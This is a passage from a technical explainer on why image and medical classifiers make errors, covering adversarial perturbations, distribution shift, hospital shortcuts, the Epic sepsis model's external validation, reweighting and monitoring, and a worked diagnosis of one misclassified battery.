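If an altered image really shows a different class, a model that keeps its original answer is wrong. Write t(x) for the label that careful people would give x. The attacker then looks for a δ within the budget such that

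t(x + δ) ≠ t(x) but h(x + δ) = h(x).

An ordinary adversarial example exploits a model that is too sensitive, while this kind of change exploits one that isn't sensitive enough.

A change that alters an image's correct label can have the same norm as one that doesn't. For example, turning nine black pixels white might close the gaps in a handwritten 3 and make it an 8, a change with an L2 length of 3. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.107 has the same length but leaves the digit easy to read. A developer who trains a model to keep its answer under every L2 change of up to 3 therefore also trains it to call the new 8 a 3.

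Standard robustness tests miss this failure and can reward it, because they score every altered image against the original label. When the model of Bartoldson and colleagues assigned an altered image the same new class as people did, the test counted its answer as wrong. A model that kept the original label would have scored higher, even though most of the people chose the new class. To detect the problem, testers need people to label the altered images, which takes far more work than running AutoAttack.

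Zhang and Sun also tried a stricter definition of robustness, which requires a classifier to give each input around a test image that input's own label. Under this definition, their CIFAR-10 classifier's certified accuracy fell from 60.12% to 54.26%. The drop doesn't show how often small changes alter what people see, because the labels of the surrounding inputs came from the estimated distributions.

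## Inputs from a different distribution

The Bayes error describes one fixed distribution, but a model in use often receives inputs from another. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner, a camera moves to a different forest, or a disease becomes more common. The error rate can then rise sharply even though nobody is attacking the model and the inputs are not ambiguous.

### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

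Developers usually draw the held-out test set at random from the same collection as the training data, so it estimates accuracy on future data from that source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this kind of test to a contract that covers only average performance on the training distribution.

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of accuracy, but only for inputs from the same source as the test set. With 10,000 test images and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. Suppose two wildlife classifiers agree on every daytime photograph and disagree on every photograph taken at night. They will get identical scores on any test set that contains only daytime photographs, however large it is.

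### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

- *Covariate shift*: P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A wildlife classifier trained mostly on daytime photographs now receives mostly night ones. Each photograph has the same correct label as before, but dark photographs are more common.
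- *Label shift*: P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. In an epidemic more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms.
- *Concept shift*: P(y | x) changes. When a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, the same patient record can get a different label.

Real shifts often combine several types. In the earlier example with one measurement, both class means moved up by 0.5, which lowered the chance that an input at 0 is positive from 50% to 27%. P(x), P(x | y) and P(y | x) all changed, while P(y) stayed the same.

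### The same test in two populations

Label shift can make a test's alarms far less reliable without changing the test. Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of alarms that are correct. If a share π of people have the disease,

PPV = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)).

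For 1,000 people, the numbers are as follows.

| | Half have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| PPV | 90% | 15.5% |

Accuracy is 90% in both populations, so it doesn't reveal the difference between them. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual score for medical models, doesn't reveal it either. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on how many patients have the disease and how many don't.

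If the new disease rate is known, the probability is easy to correct. In the first population, the odds that a person is ill are even before the test and 9 to 1 after an alarm, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 9. In the new population, the odds before the test are 2 to 98, so an alarm raises them to 18 to 98, which is again a probability of 15.5%.

### A pneumonia detector that could recognize hospitals

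A model takes a *shortcut* when it relies on a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

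Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data, at 34.2% of X-rays compared with 1.2% at the NIH. About 91% of pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. This ranking cannot separate patients with pneumonia from those without it within a single hospital system, where the network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two systems.

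That proves the shortcut was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues tested this by building training sets in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia but the rates at the two systems varied. When the disease was about ten times as common at one system, the network did better on new X-rays from the same two systems than when the rates were equal. The improvement did not carry over to X-rays from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the difference in rates. The size of the drop in Indiana is much less certain, because the data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

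Newer and larger medical models still pick up signs of which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten foundation models for tissue slides, which are large pretrained models that others adapt to particular diagnoses. The models' internal features predicted the medical center more accurately than the type of cancer. This affected classifiers built on those features, and many of their errors involved confusing a slide with slides of another class from the same center.

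*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) attributes a center's signature to many sources, including its stains, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols. This makes the signature difficult to remove. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study in which Kömen et al. standardized the stain colors and corrected the features of 20 models for differences between centers. Performance still dropped from one center to another.

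### Why models with equal scores can diverge

The hospital shortcut raised the score on the pooled test set, so ordinary training tended to favor it. D'Amour and colleagues highlighted cases in which a shortcut and the intended solution score equally well, so details such as the random starting weights determine which one the model learns. They call such a training procedure *underspecified*.

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the training data, and the correct output is their common value. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is correct whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so any difference between the starting weights remains at the end. One run might finish with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another with 0.1 and 0.9. Both models are perfect on the test set. If the sensor that supplies x₂ then fails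 and always reads 0, the first model outputs 90% of the correct value and the second outputs 10%.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep networks for photographs, medical images, language and health records. They trained each network several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and found the effect in every application. Scores on *stress tests* differed between runs, even though ordinary test scores barely changed. A stress test might compare subgroups of patients, use data from a different source, or alter one detail of an input and check how the output changes.

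The spread between runs distinguishes this problem from a mismatch between the training data and the task, which would harm all the runs in much the same way. It also suggests a partial remedy, which is to train several models and keep the one that does best on stress tests, though developers can only test for changes they have thought of.

### Three ways to measure shift

Researchers can create a shift by damaging images in controlled ways. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital artifacts such as pixelation to ImageNet photographs, at five levels of intensity. A standard ResNet-50 of the period classified about 76% of the clean photographs correctly and about 39% of the damaged ones.

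Another way is to collect the test set again. Recht et al. did this for ImageNet in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, ImageNetV2. Small differences in how people selected the photographs are a likelier cause than years of competition tuning models to the old test images. Such tuning would have changed how the models ranked, but models that ranked higher on the old set generally ranked higher on the new one too.

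*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, photos from wildlife cameras in new places and satellite images from later years. On the tissue dataset, Camelyon17, a conventionally trained network was about 93% accurate on slides from the hospitals in its training data and about 70% accurate on slides from a new hospital.

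A model's performance can change over time even within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on chest X-rays from its original dataset, but 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that extended almost a year later.

### Web-scale models and LAION-C

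These drops are historical, and many current vision models learn from very large collections of web images such as LAION, which contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are therefore no longer a shift for these models. A high score could mean either that a model copes well with unfamiliar images or just that the images are familiar.

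Their replacement benchmark applies six distortions, each at five intensity levels, to images from 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". The distortions are artificial enough to be rare on the web. They tested 58 vision models, and 19 people labeled some of the same images in a laboratory. The table also shows results for one large model, pretrained on LAION, before and after further training on the distortions.

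| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Best model against best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures replace tiles of the image | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Vertical lines: bent strips replace the image | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar |
| Glitched: shifted segments and colors | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Luminance checkerboard: light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model far ahead |
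| Geometric shapes cover the object | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model far ahead |
| Stickers: patches of other images cover the object | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model far ahead |

The model's accuracy on undistorted images from the same classes was 99.8%, so the distortions still caused a severe drop. The gains from further training show that the distorted images retain enough information for most of them to be classified. Accuracy after that training doesn't measure robustness to unfamiliar distortions, because the model had already been trained on these ones.

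Li and colleagues see a turning point in the comparison with humans, because people were far ahead of models a few years earlier. People still beat every model at the highest intensity of vertical lines, and the overall result depends on which distortions the researchers chose and how strong they made them. Although models have caught up on accuracy, they don't see as people do, since the two often failed on different images.

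The evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar is reasonable but indirect. By one standard measure of distance between image collections, it is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is (about 70 compared with 40). Models also perform worse on it, but that is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, because a very dark photograph can be familiar and still hard to label.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

Plotting each model's accuracy on the original distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one often gives a nearly straight line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found this for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The pattern held across architectures, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. Where it holds, a developer who improves a model's accuracy on the original distribution can expect its accuracy on the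 shifted one to improve too, though it will usually still be lower.

Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on normal distributions. In a simple version, two equally common classes have means at +μ and −μ, and the noise is equally strong in every direction. A linear classifier through the origin then has an accuracy of Φ(m), where m is the distance from a class mean to the classifier's boundary in standard deviations. If a shift doubles the standard deviation of the noise in every direction, every classifier's m halves. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy (m = 2) falls to 84.1%, and one with 84.1% (m = 1) falls to 69.1%. Plotting Φ⁻¹ of the accuracy after the shift against Φ⁻¹ of the accuracy before it puts all the classifiers on one line with a slope of one half.

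The line depends on the shift affecting all classifiers alike. Suppose two classifiers use different measurements and both have 84.1% accuracy. If the shift adds noise only to the second measurement, only the second classifier loses accuracy, so the two no longer lie on a common line. Miller and colleagues found weaker relations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the tissue slides of Camelyon17.

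This also reconciles the line with the findings of D'Amour and colleagues. Models with equal test scores remain roughly equal when a shift disturbs all the useful features to a similar degree, but their performance diverges when a shift removes a feature that only some of them use. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, a better score on internal data did not lead to better performance on external data.

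Training data can also move a model off the line that relates accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy on the new one. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, did much better on the older shifted test sets than models trained on ImageNet alone. Li and colleagues warn that this may reflect similarity between those test sets and CLIP's training data. A developer also can't fit the line without labeled examples from the new distribution, and a line fitted to data from one new hospital may not hold for the next.

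### From reported to external accuracy: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

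*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations, and only about 12% of those alerts were correct. The table compares the AUCs from this and later studies with Epic's own.

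| Version | Tested by | Where | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | Three sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Wong, Otles and colleagues | Michigan | 0.63 |
| 1 | Patel and colleagues, pooling three studies | 11 sites, including Michigan | 0.65 |
| 2 | Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

Part of the gap at Michigan arises because Epic and the Michigan researchers labeled sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from hospitals' billing codes and dated the start of sepsis by when clinicians acted. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and left out scores from after clinicians had intervened. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

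In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored 198,494 encounters with version 2 and judged the same scores by three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before clinicians ordered a lactic acid test, an early sign that the clinicians suspected sepsis. Differences of this size could account for much of the gap at Michigan, although Dutta and colleagues studied a newer model.

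The model's performance also depended on the patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) list one study's results from nine hospitals in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients, and 0.72 at the two where it was rarest. Label shift alone can't explain this, because the AUC doesn't depend on how common a disease is. Patients with and without sepsis must have been harder to tell apart at the hospitals where it was common. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

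Epic responded to the Michigan study by saying that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A different threshold would change the number of alerts and how many of them are correct, but not the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Version 2, from 2022, uses a more flexible type of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that version 2 beat version 1 at all four health systems studied. All four had adjusted version 2 to local data, so the study can't separate the benefit of the new design from that of local training.

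False alarms remain a problem despite the better AUC. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from a score of 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1.

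### Reweighting the data

*Importance weighting* corrects for covariate shift by counting some examples more than others. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = P′(x) / P(x),

where P is the original distribution of inputs and P′ the new one. The average of w(x) times the loss over the original data then equals the average loss on the new data. Developers can estimate the weights without labels from the new source, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

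Suppose 90% of the photographs in a wildlife collection show daytime scenes, but half of those the model is used on will show night scenes. Each daytime example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night example gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the model is wrong on 5% of daytime and 30% of night photographs, the ordinary test error is 7.5%, while the weighted error is 17.5%, the correct figure for the new mixture. The weighted estimate is less precise because a few examples carry large weights. Here, 10,000 weighted photographs give about as reliable an average as 3,600 unweighted ones.

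Weighting assumes that P(y | x) is the same in the old and new data, and that every kind of input in the new data also occurs in the old. If the old data has no night photographs, for example, no choice of weights can make up for their absence. Weighting may also do little when training a large network, because a network that already fits every example has almost no loss left to reweight.

For label shift, the weights are P′(y)/P(y), and the developer needs the new disease rate. The share of alarms, q, can supply it. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, q = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so

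π = (q − 0.1) / 0.8.

If a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises alarms for 116 of 1,000 people, the estimated disease rate is (0.116 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 2%, with no new diagnoses required. This works only if sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. If the rate is still 2% but a new scanner lowers specificity to 80%, the test raises about 214 alarms per 1,000 people, and the same formula gives a disease rate of 14%.

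### Monitoring and retraining

A hospital can monitor the model's inputs, the number of alerts or the model's accuracy. Inputs and alerts are available immediately but can mislead. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

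The number of alerts alone doesn't show whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had canceled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and more alerts may have been appropriate. Conversely, if the definition of a disease changes but the patients don't, the model's answers become wrong while its inputs and alerts still look normal. Monitoring without labels can therefore detect a harmful shift only if it changes something the hospital tracks.

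Tracking accuracy avoids this assumption but requires correct labels that arrive soon enough to act on. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week for almost six months and detected no drift. There were about 240 sepsis cases a week under their broadest definition, so a small decline in the AUC could have gone unnoticed.

Retraining on recent data can handle all three kinds of shift, provided that the data resemble what comes next and the labels are right. But a deployed model can make the labels less reliable. A common research definition of sepsis counts only patients for whom clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. The model's prediction would then help create the label that seems to confirm it. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, although sepsis rates stayed level after the hospitals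 switched to version 2.

Pooling data from more hospitals doesn't guarantee a better model, as the pneumonia detector showed. Developers can check whether a retrained model will work at a new hospital by leaving one hospital out of training and testing on it. They can check how the model handles changes over time by training on earlier patients and testing on later ones.

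## Whether robustness to one source of error carries over to another

The evidence is mixed on whether protection against one source of error also covers others. Adversarial training makes networks more accurate on some kinds of damaged images and less accurate on others, while training networks to handle damaged images gives almost no protection against an attacker.

### Adversarial training and damaged images

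In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained much of this pattern by frequency. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from pixel to pixel and carry edges and fine texture. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies.

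Image corruptions differ in which frequencies they change. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, so it contains far more fine detail than a natural image does. Lowering the contrast of an image x with mean m multiplies x − m by a factor c below 1, which changes the image by (c − 1)(x − m). This change is a scaled copy of the image minus its mean, so it is mostly low-frequency, as natural images are. Fog is also mostly low-frequency.

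The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with some of these types of damage, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% |
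| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise and most kinds of blur, but reduced it on images with fog or altered contrast or brightness. The brightness result mostly reflects the network's lower accuracy on undamaged images, since the change in brightness lowered its accuracy by only another 0.2 percentage points. Fog is a clearer failure, because it lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 14.6 points and the ordinary network's by 6.3.

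Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how one averages the results. Mean accuracy on damaged images rose from 77% to 81%, but the usual summary score got 8% worse. That score averages the ratio of the new error rate to the old one for each type of damage, so it gives a lot of weight to fog, where the error rate nearly tripled from 10.0% to 27.4%.

Yin and colleagues also tested the frequency explanation by adding noise of a fixed L2 length and varying only its frequencies. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise was at the lowest frequencies, but the other two did far better with high-frequency noise. Both kinds of training apparently make a network rely less on fine detail and more on the coarse patterns that fog hides.

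Training on noise does not always protect a network against damage with the same mix of frequencies. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched the frequencies of fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images contain so much low-frequency information. Training with AutoAugment, a varied set of image transformations, worked better. It raised mean accuracy on damaged images to 86% and helped with every type of damage except pixelation, even though its designers had tuned it only for accuracy on undamaged images.

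### From artificial changes to new photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to artificial changes, such as fog added by software, predicts robustness to new, unmodified photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to improve robustness.

More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so the researchers separated robustness from accuracy. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one. The function β gives the acc₂ that ordinary models with the same acc₁ typically reach. *Effective robustness* is

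ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

and *relative robustness* is the change in acc₂ that a technique produces in a given model. Suppose ordinary models with 76% accuracy typically score 64% on the new photographs, and those with 70% typically score 57%. Adversarial training lowers one model's original accuracy from 76% to 70%, and it then scores 60% on the new photographs. Its effective robustness is +3 points, but its relative robustness is −4, so the developer would have been better off without the training.

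On ImageNetV2, the re-collected test set, effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image damage and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. These correlations may be somewhat too low, because even the best of the accurate models had an effective robustness of only about 2 points, and sampling error obscures differences that small. But such small gains also mean that no technique helped much. People score about equally well on the original and new test sets, so the new photographs weren't simply harder to label.

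Adversarial training helped with some natural changes. Two tests used neighboring video frames and scored each model on the frame it handled worst, which resembles an attack with a small budget. Adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on these tests, but their relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for ResNet-50 models. The clearest gain was on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7.

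One reason for the weak transfer may be that adversarial training discards non-robust features that would have stayed predictive after the shift. Such features aren't necessarily sensitive to other kinds of change, as *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out, so discarding them may not improve accuracy on new data.

More varied training data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. A model trained on 300 times as many images as usual gained nothing. Later work on CLIP supports the emphasis on variety. According to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), Fang et al. traced CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of its training data. Miller and colleagues found that models' accuracy before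 and after many shifts is linearly related, but they say this doesn't extend to attacks. Ordinary models have almost no accuracy under attack, however accurate they are otherwise.

### When the data change under an attacked model

A shift can also change how much protection adversarial training provides. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, using a shift that loses no information. Suppose an input has d values, all uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its label is 1 if the first value is above ½ and 0 otherwise. The Bayes error is zero. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε succeeds only when the first value is within ε of ½, which has probability 2ε.

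Now rearrange the inputs with an invertible map. Inputs labeled 1 go to points where the *mean* of all d values is above ½, and the others go to points where it is at most ½. The inputs are still uniformly distributed, and the Bayes error is still zero because the new mean reveals the label. But an attacker who moves every value by ε in the same direction also moves the mean by ε, and the mean of many independent values is nearly always close to ½. The error under attack is now at least

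1 − 1/(4dε²).

For 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the map raises the error under attack from 6.3% to at least 91.7% for the classifier with no ordinary error. A classifier that always answers "1" would be wrong half the time with or without an attacker, so after the map it would have the lower error under attack.

Ding and colleagues found a similar effect in real images by pushing the pixel values of CIFAR-10 toward black or white:

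x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

The image is unchanged at p = 2. At p = 16, pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.09 and 0.91. The researchers trained new networks on each version and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. Normally trained networks were almost as accurate at p = 16 as at p = 2, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 43.2% to 79.7%.

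Some gain is expected, because the formula moves many pixel values apart while the attacker's budget stays the same. But distance doesn't explain all of it, since three versions of MNIST scaled to have the same average distance between classes still differed in robustness, at 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6%. Brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 also changed robust accuracy considerably, so a figure measured with one camera's exposure settings may not apply to another's, even after retraining.

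Developers often can't retrain a model before the data change. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this situation by attacking 706 existing models, most of them adversarially trained, on damaged or newly collected images. The table shows four CIFAR-10 models, attacked with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model | Original images | Shifted images | Original images, attacked | Shifted images, attacked |
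|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model (2023) | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| Basic PGD training, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| CARD-Deck, designed for damaged images | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT, designed for damaged images | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

CARD-Deck and PLAT were the most accurate on images under distribution shift, but they classified almost no images correctly under adversarial attack. Typical damage, like random noise, rarely turns an image into one of the nearest images that the model gets wrong. Accuracy on damaged images therefore doesn't protect a model against attackers without a further step, such as randomized smoothing's vote over noisy copies of the image.

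The average CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks lost 18 points of robust accuracy under these shifts. Li and colleagues found that more robust models lost more points and concluded that improving robustness on the original images brings diminishing returns. However, the most robust model in their main comparison kept a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy than the least robust one, 63% compared with 58%. One model lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, so a noisy camera could remove most of that model's protection.

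For most shifts, a model's robust accuracy after the shift was close to a linear function of its robust accuracy before it. Extending this trend, the researchers predicted that even a model with perfect robust accuracy on the original images would reach only 66% robust accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. The CIFAR-10 prediction is a rough estimate because it extends the line from about 71% to 100% robust accuracy on the original images.

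Combining defenses has not yet solved the problem. One model trained against several attacks and with a method designed for distribution shift had a robust accuracy of 26.2% on shifted images, below the 30.2% of basic PGD training. Newer papers also test models under both attacks and distribution shift. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses OODRobustBench, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) runs PGD on damaged and newly collected images.

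### Natural changes chosen by an attacker

The image-editing attack by Song and colleagues lies between an attack and a distribution shift. It can change backgrounds, weather, and the material and color of surfaces, and it combines edits when that brings the model closer to an error. Within its limit of 100 queries, it fooled eight ImageNet classifiers on 78% to 98% of images. The rates were highest on the two adversarially trained models. Both are older networks, so this is weak evidence that adversarial training makes natural edits more harmful, but the training clearly didn't prevent the edits from working.

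Each edited image could plausibly come from a shifted distribution, but the attacker chooses the edit after seeing the model's scores. If each edit had a 5% chance of fooling the model, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 edits would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. So a model that this search nearly always fools could still be accurate on ordinary photographs taken in fog or at dusk.

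A second experiment was closer to a distribution shift. Song and colleagues took editing instructions that had worked against a Swin transformer and applied them unchanged to 21,500 new images of the same classes. ResNet-50 mislabeled 49.5% of them. That figure includes images it would have mislabeled anyway, and a standard ResNet-50 is wrong on about 24% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. With instructions from a simplified attack that lacked the guided search, the figure was 33.4%. The search therefore seems to find weaknesses that different images and models share, although part of the gap arises because classes without a successful instruction counted as zero. Since only a language model vetted the edits, people might also mislabel some of the images.

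### Diagnosing one wrong prediction

Four checks can narrow down the cause of a single error.

1. **Ask whether people agree on the label.** Show several people the exact input the model received, without its recorded label. If they disagree, the classes probably overlap at this input. If they all give the model's answer, the recorded label is probably wrong. If they all give the recorded label, the model made a real error.
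2. **Repeat the input with fresh noise.** Photograph or measure the same object again, perhaps 20 times. If the model is usually right on the new measurements, noise in the first one is the likely cause. If it is usually wrong, something more persistent is responsible. Adding noise to the stored file is a poor substitute because the original noise is still in it.
3. **Compare random with chosen changes of equal size.** If a trusted copy of the original input exists, subtract it from the received version to find the change δ. Then apply 1,000 random changes of the same L2 length to the copy. If δ flips the label and none of the random changes do, random noise of that size is an unlikely cause. An attacker may have chosen δ, but compression and color correction also produce changes that aren't random. Without a trusted copy, the developer can run PGD on a correctly classified image, but success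 shows only that the model is vulnerable, as nearly all undefended networks are.
4. **Check whether errors cluster by source or date.** Compare error rates on labeled inputs from different cameras, sites or weeks. A jump after a change of equipment points to distribution shift. An attacker who sends many inputs through one account can also produce a cluster.

Some causes of error can't be separated. If a photograph is too noisy for people to label and the object is gone, nobody can tell whether a clearer picture would have settled the label. A new sensor that is noisier than the old one introduces both noise and shift. If an attacker submits a real photograph taken in fog, nobody can tell from the image alone whether the attacker chose it to fool the model. Causes can also combine, as when a shift moves an input close to the decision boundary and ordinary noise then moves it across.

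### An invented case

A hypothetical recycling plant uses cameras and a classifier to remove batteries from scrap metal, and the classifier labels one battery "can". Five workers who look at the image separately all say "battery", so class overlap and a wrong recorded label are unlikely. They photograph the battery 20 more times with the same camera. The classifier mislabels 17 of the new photos, which suggests that random noise isn't the main cause.

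The camera's own copy of the image is identical to the file the classifier received, so nobody altered the file on the way and there is no δ to test. The engineers instead test changes to one of the three correctly classified photographs. None of 1,000 random changes with an L2 length of 0.5 flips the label, but PGD flips it at the same length. This shows that the classifier is vulnerable to attack, but not that anyone attacked it. Someone could still have altered the battery itself, so the workers clean it and check it for stickers. They find none, and the classifier still misclassifies it.

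The plant has two cameras, and the error was on an image from the newer one, installed two weeks earlier. Workers label 200 recent images from each camera. The classifier is wrong on 4 images (2%) from the old camera and 30 (15%) from the new one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But if both cameras photograph similar objects and the new one only adds errors, about 2 in every 15 of its errors would have happened with the old camera too. To check whether this error is one of them, the engineers photograph the same battery 20 times with the old camera. The classifier is right 19 times, which ties the error to the new camera.

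The new camera might be noisier or record colors differently. Averaging 16 of its photographs reduces independent random noise to a quarter, but the classifier still labels the battery a can. When the engineers match the new camera's colors to the old one's, the classifier gets 18 of 20 photographs right. The color difference is therefore the main cause of the error on this battery, and the plant can recalibrate the camera or retrain the classifier on the new camera's images. The engineers should then label another 200 images from the new camera, because the other errors may have had a different cause.
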